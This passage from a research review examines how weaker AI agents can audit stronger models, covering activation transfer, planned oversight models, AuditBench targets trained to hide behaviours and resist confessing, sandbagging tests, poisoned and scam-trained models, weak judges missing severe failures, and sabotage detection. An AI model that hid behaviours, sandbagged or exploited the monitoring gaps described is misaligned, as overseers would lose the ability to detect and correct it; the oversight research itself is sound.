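Such a translation may be simpler than the projections suggest. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared way of representing the world even when trained separately. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested whether one language model could use another's activations in place of its own.

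Suppose one model, the recipient, reads "The capital of Germany is" and answers "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues take the activations of another model, the donor, at the word "France", convert them, and substitute them for the recipient's activations at "Germany". The transfer has worked if the recipient now answers "Paris".

The conversion only rotates the activations and multiplies them all by one number:

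$$\hat{z}_B = \mu_B + sR(z_A - \mu_A)$$

Here $z_A$ is the donor's activations for one subject, such as France, and $\hat{z}_B$ is the converted version. The averages over all subjects are $\mu_A$ in the donor and $\mu_B$ in the recipient. The rotation $R$ and the scale $s$ come from two tables, $\tilde{Z}_A$ and $\tilde{Z}_B$, which hold the activations of each model for the same subjects with the average subtracted:

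$$\tilde{Z}_B\tilde{Z}_A^\top = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert\tilde{Z}_B\rVert_F}{\lVert\tilde{Z}_A\rVert_F}$$

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that here gives the rotation that best aligns the two tables. The scale measures how spread out one set of activations is relative to the other. A computer can calculate both directly, without the gradual training a neural network needs.

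Suppose, for example, that there are only two numbers per subject, the donor's average is (1, 1), the recipient's is (5, 5), the rotation is a quarter turn anticlockwise and the scale is 3.

| Subject | Donor's activations | After subtracting the average | After a quarter turn | Multiplied by 3, plus the recipient's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (5, 11) |
| Germany | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) |
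| Japan | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (8, 2) |
| Italy | (3, 2) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 11) |

Someone who knew both models' activations for France, Germany and Japan could use them to work out the rotation and scale, then predict where the recipient represents Italy. The prediction works only if the countries have the same arrangement in both models, because a rotation and a single scale factor can't bend the arrangement or stretch it in one direction.

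The example also shows why Li and colleagues' similarity measure could be misleading. They compared activations directly and found a similarity of 96.6% between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B, but only 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. In the example, France is (2, 0) in the donor after subtracting the average and (0, 6) in the recipient. Comparing these directly gives a similarity of zero, although the models arrange the countries identically. Qwen's low similarity therefore doesn't show that it organises concepts differently from Llama.

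Real models match only approximately. Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, using facts about capitals, authors and other topics. They fitted each rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects not in those facts. In the median pair, 41% of transfers produced the donor's answer. Using the recipient's own activations instead of the donor's worked 55% of the time, so 55% is a more sensible ceiling than 100%. Control conversions, such as random rotations, worked at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible conversions rarely beat the rotation, and a small trained network did so in only one pair.

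*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers an explanation for why a rotation works. The activations of two concepts can be multiplied together, number by number, and the results added up. If two models agree on this sum for every pair of concepts, their activations can differ only by a rotation. In the example, every sum is nine times as large in the recipient as in the donor, because nine is the square of the scale. The sum for France and Germany, for instance, is −2 in the donor and −18 in the recipient. In real language models, the sums had a correlation of 0.76, so the agreement is substantial but far from exact.

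### From a larger model to a smaller one

A weak agent needs to translate activations from a larger model into a smaller one. Cheng and colleagues tested translation in both directions between four pairs of models from the same family. The table gives the percentage of successful transfers, with the result for the recipient's own activations in brackets.

| Models | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
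|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 43 (46) | 45 (53) |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | 39 (63) | 43 (65) |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 7B | 37 (56) | 45 (65) |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 39 (53) | 45 (51) |

In all four, transfer worked less often from larger to smaller, by an average of 5 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the smaller models themselves, since three of the four also did worse with their own activations. Relative to the recipients' results with their own activations, transfer was on average 74% as successful from larger to smaller and 77% as successful from smaller to larger, so direction made little difference. Across all 20 pairs, the median was 39% for the 13 that ran from larger to smaller and 44% for the other 7, but many of these models were close in size.

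A bigger gap in size didn't matter much either. Transfers to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked 39% of the time from the 7-billion version and 38% of the time from the 14-billion version.

These results are encouraging for weak agents, but the test was fairly easy because Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models could recall. The converted activations only had to identify France, and the recipient then recalled the capital itself. The experiment can't show what happens when the larger model represents a concept that the smaller one lacks.

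The transfer must also lose some information. Qwen2.5 14B uses 5,120 numbers to represent each token and the 1.5-billion-parameter version uses 1,536, so a rotation from the first to the second discards at least 3,584 independent directions. This does little harm to well-known facts, which seem to need few directions. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 256 most important directions in each model, the transfer was still 74% as accurate as before. But information found only in the larger model could lie mostly in the discarded directions, and a test on shared facts wouldn't reveal this.

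Cheng and colleagues found that the donor's activations did recover 18% of the facts that a recipient had stored but failed to recall on its own. A small reader might therefore understand slightly more of a larger model than the reader's own answers suggest, but only about things the reader has already learned.

A close match between two models' activations also doesn't guarantee that a tool built for one will work on the other. According to the subtitle of *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), better alignment between activations does not mean better transfer of probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. A weak agent that translates a target's activations should therefore test its conclusions on the target rather than rely on how well the translation seems to fit.

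On 29 November 2026, four days after *Plato's Key* came out, tsogt drew a much stronger conclusion in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*. tsogt writes that the platonic representation hypothesis is right and that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The essay begins with a party game in which a player must describe a secret word, usually something simple such as chocolate or the sun, using only 33 permitted words.

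Players of the game can communicate a lot with few words, just as a few hundred directions can carry much of what a model needs to identify a country. But the game relies on both players already knowing what chocolate is. Cheng and colleagues' results support the first half of tsogt's claim for ordinary facts in models of moderate size. They don't establish the second half, because the recipient uses the donor's activations to answer "Paris" without reporting anything about the donor, and using activations is different from interpreting them.

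Combining the two methods would test the claim more directly. Researchers could train a small model to describe its own features, as Li and colleagues did, and then give it a larger model's activations through a rotation. The small model would need no labelled examples from the larger one. If its descriptions predicted the larger model's activations well, including for features the small model lacks, tsogt would have a much stronger case. Li and colleagues came close to this experiment with their pre-trained projection, but their explainer was larger than its target.

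### Learning from a billion experiments

Transluce is planning a more ambitious reader that would learn about a target from the results of experiments on it. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes this reader as an oversight model that would answer questions such as when a target sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability.

The plan turns each question into a short computer program. For sandbagging, the program takes a description of a type of task, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit it. The target does each task twice, once with the task labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program reports whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

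Running the program tests one type of task. To find out where the target sandbags, an investigator needs to work from the result back to the types of task that would produce it. Transluce would train a model to do this with ordinary next-token prediction, by having the program print that the gap was above 1.5 before it prints the type of task. A model trained to continue such records learns to name types of task that are likely to show the gap.

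This could suggest hypotheses that a weak agent wouldn't have thought of, and the agent could run the program to check each one. But the quality of the suggestions would depend on the training inputs. Steinhardt warns that an unnatural selection of inputs could lead to poor inferences, and an oversight model that had never seen a type of task in its records would be unlikely to suggest it.

Transluce wants about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, for a total of a billion records and around a trillion tokens. It expects to collect the programs by having an AI assistant adapt experiments from research papers. In one example, the program compares activations in Qwen2.5-7B when the model agrees with a user's false belief and when it corrects the user. The oversight model would have to predict the average difference between the two sets of activations.

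According to Transluce, the training data can never be wrong, because each record contains whatever happened when the program ran. This is true of measurements such as the difference in activations, but when a program uses a judge, the record contains only the judge's judgment. If the target is much stronger than Qwen3-32B, the judge may miss that a reply is slightly worse than the target's best work, in which case the oversight model will learn that the target wasn't sandbagging. A weak agent would also depend on Claude Opus 4.8 to write the tasks.

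For rare behaviours, Transluce plans a second stage of training, in which the oversight model gets a reward for finding prompts that bring out a given behaviour. It proposes a distribution $Q$ over prompts $x$ and replies $y$, and its reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim Q}\left[\log P_0(x) + \log P_S(y\mid x) - \log Q(x,y) + \lambda J(x,y)\right]$$

The first term favours natural prompts and the second favours replies the target is likely to give. The third rewards variety, so the oversight model doesn't keep proposing the same prompt. The judge's verdict $J$ records whether the reply shows the behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets how much the verdict counts.

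Steinhardt imagines an oversight model looking for cases where the target switches language without being asked. Asking for a reply in two languages earns a poor reward because it requests the switch. Asking about a Portuguese word with no exact English translation works better. Most of the reward doesn't depend on the oversight model's ability, because the target calculates how likely each reply is. A small model could therefore learn from this training, but it would still have to produce promising prompts often enough to earn a reward.

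The planned sizes of the oversight model grow in stages.

| Goal | Training records | Parameters of the oversight model |
|---|---|---|
| Learn individual tasks | about 10,000 | 1–8 billion |
| Transfer skills between about 100 tasks | about 100,000 | 8–30 billion |
| Beat simple baselines on tasks without specific training | about 1 million | about 30 billion |
| Beat the results of the first stage without specific training | about 10 million | about 100 billion |

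If the target is Qwen2.5-7B, as in the worked example, the first-stage oversight model could be smaller than its target, but the final one would be about 14 times the target's size. Transluce's *Research* page describes the aim as specialised models that are "superhuman" at testing other models and answering questions about them, so Transluce isn't trying to keep its oversight model weak.

The approach could still suit a weak agent. A model trained on millions of experiments on one target might gain detailed knowledge of that target while remaining poor at programming, persuasion or long-term planning. It would be generally less capable than the target, and so perhaps less dangerous, but stronger in the area that matters for the investigation.

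The compute needed to produce the records may be a bigger obstacle. The sandbagging program needs 40 replies from the target for each record. If every program needed as many, a billion records would take 40 billion replies. Many programs would need less compute, since some only read activations, but the amount grows with the size of the target. The records are also about one target, so a new model would need at least some new experiments.

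### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, and an oversight model that predicted these changes could warn developers before training. Transluce published two reports on this problem in November 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (4 November) and *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* (6 November).

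Transluce's plan treats fine-tuning as one more kind of experiment, in which a program fine-tunes the target on some data and measures how its behaviour changes. A training set is usually too long for the oversight model to read in full, so it would predict the measurement from a random sample of the examples. That sample could miss the cause of a side effect. If one example in a thousand is responsible, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including it. A stronger oversight model would have the same problem with the same sample, but a weak one could partly compensate by reading many samples.

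A weak model's predictions about fine-tuning are easy to check, because anyone with access to the target can train it and compare the result with the prediction. But they would be most useful for the largest targets, where people could afford the fewest checks because fine-tuning costs the most.

A scaling law, which describes how performance changes as a model or its training data grows, could show whether a weak oversight model is good enough, but researchers would have to vary the oversight model's size and the target's size separately. If accuracy depended mainly on the number of past experiments, a small model could keep up with a larger target by training on more of them. If accuracy instead fell steadily as the target grew, more experiments would only delay the point at which the small model became too inaccurate.

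Average accuracy could also hide the failures that matter most. Steinhardt expects overall prediction error to fall smoothly with scale, but performance on some tasks to stay at chance until the model reaches a certain size. A small oversight model might therefore predict most effects of fine-tuning quite well and still miss a class of side effects that a larger one would catch.

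## How well do agents investigate models more capable than themselves?

In most experiments, the investigating agent has been more capable than its target, so the results are only indirect evidence about weaker agents. An early example is FIND, a 2023 benchmark by the MIT group that later built MAIA. An agent based on GPT-4 investigated small functions whose behaviour the researchers already knew, rather than parts of a real model. It tried inputs, observed the outputs and described what each function did. It sometimes worked out the general pattern but tended to miss local details, such as a small range of inputs where the function behaved differently.

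In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used their tool SimpleAudit to vary the capability of both the target and the models examining it. Other researchers have asked language models to read a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the network. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this with small networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the tests at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

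| Experiment | Investigator | Target | Which was stronger | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND, 2023 | GPT-4 | Small functions with known behaviour | Investigator | Sometimes found the general pattern, often missed local details |
| MAIA, 2024 | GPT-4V | Image-recognition networks | Investigator | Often about as accurate as human experts |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours | Investigator | Found the behaviour in 22% to 58% of runs, depending on the tool |
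| HYVE, 2026 | Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly small transformers | Investigator | Sonnet was right about 75% of components, GPT-5.4 about 63% |
| SimpleAudit, 2026 | Qwen3.5 models from 4B to 122B, and GPT-5 | Qwen3.5 models from 4B to 35B | Investigator, or equal | The 4B judge missed 44% of severe failures, the 35B and 122B judges about 10% |
| Weight reading, games, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Networks with about 17,000 weights | Investigator, by far | Both named the right game every time |
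| Weight reading, poisoned models, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Language models with 190 million parameters | Investigator, by far | Often picked out the poisoned model, never found what triggered it |

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

The main AuditBench targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else.

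Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by only showing it good replies or by also penalising confessions. Combining these methods gave four targets for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each tool. It could write up to 25,000 tokens per investigation before submitting its ten guesses. The table shows how often at least one guess was right. In the scaffolded versions of a tool, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives all the target's replies at once.

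| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion (the target continues plain text), scaffolded | 58.0 |
| User sampling (the target writes the user's next message), scaffolded | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering (altering activations to make the target more honest) | 22.3 |

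The second model in the scaffolded tools was also Haiku 4.5, so these tools raised the success rate by 16 to 23 percentage points without using a model more capable than the agent. Much of the gain probably came from making the agent do what it could already do. When given text completion without scaffolding, the agent didn't use it at all in two thirds of the runs. Developers could improve a weak agent in the same way without trusting a stronger model.

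The target's training mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and were penalised for confessing. Tools that read or alter the target's internals raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on targets whose training penalised confessions. All these targets come from the same base model, so a target can become much harder to investigate without becoming more capable.

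Sheshadri and colleagues report results for only one investigator, so AuditBench doesn't show how quickly success falls as the agent gets weaker. They released the targets and the agent, so someone could replace Haiku with a model clearly weaker than the 70-billion-parameter target, such as Llama 3.1 8B. But that experiment would cover only part of the problem, because flattery is probably no harder to recognise in a very capable model than in a poor one, unlike a mistake in an advanced proof.

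### What a weak judge misses

SimpleAudit divides the investigator's work between an auditor model, which holds a multi-turn conversation with the target, and a judge model, which grades the transcript. The targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in a normal version and a version with its ability to refuse requests removed. The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 122 billion parameters, plus GPT-5. The main tests used eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and legal matters.

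The judge gives each conversation a grade $s_i$ from 0, for the most severe failure, to 4. The target's score over $N$ conversations is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Suppose a target fails severely in two of eight conversations and gets the top grade in the other six. Its score is 75. If the judge gives one of the severe failures the top grade, the score rises to 87.5, and the target looks safer only because the judge made a mistake.

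Gautam and colleagues measured how often judges miss severe failures, using GPT-5's grades as the reference. The 4B judge graded 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had graded as severe as only minor or as no failure. The 9B judge also missed too many for practical use. The 35B and 122B judges each missed about 10%, and GPT-5 missed 4% when compared with its own earlier grades. A larger judge therefore helped a lot up to 35 billion parameters, but hardly at all from there to 122 billion. This fits the idea that judging these conversations takes a fixed level of ability, although the reference grades came from another model and not a human.

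Gautam and colleagues required every auditor and judge to be at least as capable as the target, because they believed a weaker model couldn't reliably probe or grade a stronger one. They didn't test this assumption, and their discussion of the capability gap between auditor and target covers only what happens as the auditor gets stronger.

If the rule also applied to the comparison of judges, the 4B judge missed 44% of severe failures by a target of its own size. In that case, the judge was too weak for the task even when the target was no more capable than itself. It would presumably do no better with a more capable target, but a 35B judge might still grade a much stronger target well if the failures were easy to recognise.

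A side experiment may well have unintentionally paired a judge with a more capable target. The 35B model judged several targets, including a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters. The judge is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3.5 billion parameters on each token, while this target uses all 27 billion. The judge gave the 27B model higher safety scores than it gave a target with the judge's own design, by about 12 points on one set of scenarios. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the larger number of active parameters may have made the 27B model safer. But the judge may also have missed some of the 27B model's failures, and scores from a single judge aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

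### What a weak auditor never provokes

A judge can grade only what happens in the conversation, which depends partly on the auditor. To measure how much each role affected the scores, Gautam and colleagues calculated a statistic called partial eta squared:

$$\eta_f^2 = \frac{SS_f}{SS_f + SS_{\text{res}}}$$

Here $SS_f$ is the variation in scores due to one factor, such as the choice of auditor, and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the variation that none of the factors explains. The values for different factors don't have to add up to 1.

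| Factor | Qwen3.5 auditors and judges only | GPT-5 included |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The target affected the scores most, as it should, but the auditor also had a considerable effect. It changed the comparisons between targets as well as the overall level of the scores, because a stronger auditor doesn't lower every score equally, as a uniformly stricter judge would. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the scores of the normal targets all fell into a narrow band, which made it hard to tell which target was safer.

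An auditor that is too weak makes the opposite mistake, because it doesn't put enough pressure on the target to reveal its failures. If a company used the same auditor on each new generation of models, scores might improve because the models had become safer, or because the auditor had become too weak to expose their failures. Repeating the audit reduces random variation. For normal targets, a single run's score was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and nine runs reduced this to 0.9 points. But repetition wouldn't show why the scores had improved, because it doesn't help the auditor find failures that it never provokes.

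The auditor's size seemed to matter less with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor explores a target's behaviour and a judge scores it on 38 dimensions. Gautam and colleagues tried their 35B and 122B models in each of these two roles, on normal targets and on targets altered so that they couldn't refuse. With all four pairings of auditor and judge, a randomly chosen run on an altered target scored worse for concerning behaviour than a randomly chosen run on a normal one at least 99% of the time. But removing a model's refusals changes its behaviour drastically, and both auditors were at least as capable as the targets. According to Gautam and colleagues, Petri's developers found that an auditor's capability limits its effectiveness.

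Petri's results in AuditBench suggest that a second auditor can be useful even when it does worse overall. Its auditor was again Haiku 4.5, which ran 106 standard scenarios. With summaries of these conversations, the main agent detected targets that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it detected targets that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. A group of weak auditors with different approaches might therefore cover more behaviours than any one of them, as long as the agent that reads their reports keeps investigating on its own.

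### Reading weights without running the network

Weight reading involves the most extreme mismatch in the other direction, since frontier models examine networks that can do only one small task. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a simple video game and asked which game it was. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the network, yet it correctly answered "Breakout" with 99% confidence. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test with four such networks and also tried weaker models as readers.

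| Reader | Games named correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 |

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed, and answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. All these readers were far more capable than the networks. Qwen3.8-27B has more than a million times as many parameters as its target and still failed on most attempts. Being more capable than the target isn't enough to succeed, and the size of the gap may matter less than whether the reader has the skill the task needs.

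When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights, the performance of Astra and Opus 5.5 fell to chance, so both had been using the weights. But the task was easier than it sounds, because a person can recognise the game from a simple picture of the largest weights in the first layer. Each input to these networks corresponds to a square on a 10 by 10 board and a type of object, such as the player or an obstacle, so the picture shows where the objects appear.

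Three networks for less familiar games showed that seeing this layout is different from understanding the network. In one, Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up from nine holes and the player hits them by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and identified the game, but wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another, the player is an asteroid that dodges bullets from a spaceship. Astra got the movement almost exactly right, but called the game Frogger and missed that the spaceship fired the bullets.

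*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a similar failure by Claude Opus 5.5, which read small networks trained to classify images. When the researchers reordered the class labels, Opus still found how the network split its outputs, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It apparently relied on the usual label order to interpret the pattern.

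Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that some of the more impressive results didn't come from reading raw weights alone. Astra wrote Python programs to find and fix a fault that made Qwen3.5-0.8B repeat itself endlessly. The fix changed 0.016% of the small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Tools like these would probably help a weak agent even more, because a program can search millions of numbers that the agent couldn't read directly.

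Training can also supply the skill. *Weight Oracles* (2026) presents an explainer, built from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, that takes the weights of small transformers as input. After its developers divided the calculation into steps, the explainer learned to predict the outputs of transformers it hadn't seen, with 99.0% accuracy. In an earlier attempt at one part of the calculation, its accuracy stalled at about 45%, which a simple classifier could reach without looking at the weights. The explainer was still much larger than its targets, so the result shows only that a fairly small model can learn to read weights.

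### Picking out a poisoned model

Identifying a game is very different from auditing a language model, so Goworek and colleagues tried a more realistic task. They trained small language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some so that a particular keyword made them produce gibberish. Astra received the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text files and had to identify the poisoned one without running any code.

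When the poison was present throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs. When it was present only at the end, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10. Guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker investigator, also did well when the poison was present throughout, choosing correctly in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. When the poison was present only at the end, it chose correctly in 8 of 21.

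Neither model found the keyword. In the easier version, Astra noticed that a few rare tokens had been trained in one model but not in the other, and took them for the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish, which drew on every token the model had. In the harder version, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. An auditor can therefore pick the right model but explain its choice incorrectly, and a developer who acted on Astra's explanation would look for the wrong problem.

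Goworek and colleagues made the task harder by training small add-ons for another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two gave it a harmless personality and two made it lie or run scams. Astra picked the malicious add-on in 23 of 32 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B picked correctly in 14. When the malicious add-on inserted harmful links or refused to help only after a keyword appeared, Astra did no better than chance in 64 attempts. Astra never described what any of the malicious add-ons did.

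These failures came from an investigator that was far more capable than its targets but couldn't run them. A weak agent that can run the target has a big advantage here because it can test whether a suspected keyword does anything, though it would still have to think of the keyword.

### A weaker model reads a stronger model's work

In one result from the Turing Institute, the investigator is the weaker model, though only in a limited sense. Astra can write the weights of a Breakout network directly, without training, and the network scores about 503 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, can't do this well, and its own network scored 14. Yet Sol translated Astra's network into a Python program that chose the same move in every game state Goworek and colleagues tested.

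Sol was weaker than Astra, which designed the network, but not weaker than the network itself, which can only play Breakout. Astra had also made the network unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of its units act as simple switches. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. A network that learns by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, and any strategy it has is much harder to identify.

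The result still shows that an investigator can understand something it couldn't build. If strong models wrote parts of future systems in this explicit form, weaker agents could check those parts. But recognising handwritten digits has no obvious set of rules, and on that task Astra's hand-written networks averaged only 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network. Hand-written networks are therefore not yet a practical replacement for the models people most want to investigate.

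### Does general capability predict success?

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared nine AI auditors on records of research projects, some of them sabotaged. Auditors with greater general capability tended to be better at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones (correlation of 0.59) and at identifying what was wrong (0.84). The researchers caution that the comparison involves few models and doesn't establish a general scaling relationship.

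With only nine auditors, a correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.9. The auditors also examined research records rather than another model. The evidence suggests that more capable auditors do better, but it isn't enough to predict how much worse an agent would do if it were one generation behind its target.

### Where investigations go wrong

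An agent can fail because it never comes up with the right hypothesis, doesn't test it properly, or misinterprets the result. AuditBench contains clear examples of the first problem. Some of its targets are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discuss specific laws. On one version, Haiku found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs when it also received a list of features active in the target, some of them related to AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two scaffolded tools. The agent was the same each time, so it could already have tested the idea in ordinary chat by asking a few questions about legislation, but it rarely came up with the idea there.

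Something similar happened with the target that favours Anthropic researchers. Haiku rarely suspected this until a tool made the target write the user's messages. The imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic, so Haiku compared how the target treated people from different companies. It then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the target's training. A weak agent might follow up such a clue just as well. The tool revealed the behaviour by reproducing material from the target's training, so how the target was trained matters here.

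Clues don't always help, because an agent may fit them to an idea it already has. Another target becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar behavior in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

Poor testing caused failures too. When Haiku read the Petri summaries, it asked the target only about a third as many questions, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. When it prefilled the target's response, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway, so the experiment revealed little. Fixing these mistakes doesn't require deep understanding. A set procedure could make even a weak agent ask a minimum number of varied questions before it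 settles on an answer.

A capability gap could matter most when agents misjudge results, and these errors may be harder to fix. With honesty steering, targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and Haiku spent its time on these false leads. SimpleAudit's 4B judge passed nearly half of the severe failures it was shown.

Researchers could measure these problems separately by giving a weak agent three versions of the same investigation. In the first, it would work alone. In the second, it would receive a list of possible behaviours that included the right one, and would have to design its own tests. In the third, it would also receive the results of well-designed tests, and would only have to decide which behaviour they supported. A large improvement from the first version to the second would mean that the agent mainly lacked hypotheses, while poor results in the third would mean that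 it couldn't judge the evidence. The AuditBench targets would suit this experiment because their hidden behaviours are known and agents much less capable than Llama 3.3 70B are easy to find.

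## What does weak-to-strong supervision tell us about weak investigators?

Researchers have rarely asked a weaker model to investigate a stronger one, but since 2023 they have often had weaker models teach or judge stronger ones. This work is part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

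The best-known result is that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels, mistakes included, usually outperforms that weaker model. Whether this helps a weak investigator depends on where the improvement comes from.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, and its performance served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from its supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

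$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, so weak supervision has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also get 60%, for a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in the computing power used to train them. Nearly every student outperformed its supervisor, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

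| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Fell |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Stayed poor |

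Burns and colleagues improved some of these results. On the language benchmarks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident answers, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they got better results by using models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next larger one. Neither method helped in every setting. EleutherAI later had a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise Llama 3 8B, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. But most of the extra techniques EleutherAI tried made no consistent difference.

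Burns and colleagues think a student can beat its supervisor because it already represents the right answer from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. In support of this, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo models. Early checkpoints couldn't surpass a weak supervisor, and the ability appeared fairly abruptly later on. In the mathematical model they use to explain this, the student improves at first and then stops at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias, so scattered mistakes do less harm than mistakes in the same direction.

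### Nine copies of Claude work on the problem

By 2026, AI agents had got much further with a small version of this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion that had to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

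According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, though the agents had not used either task to develop it. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

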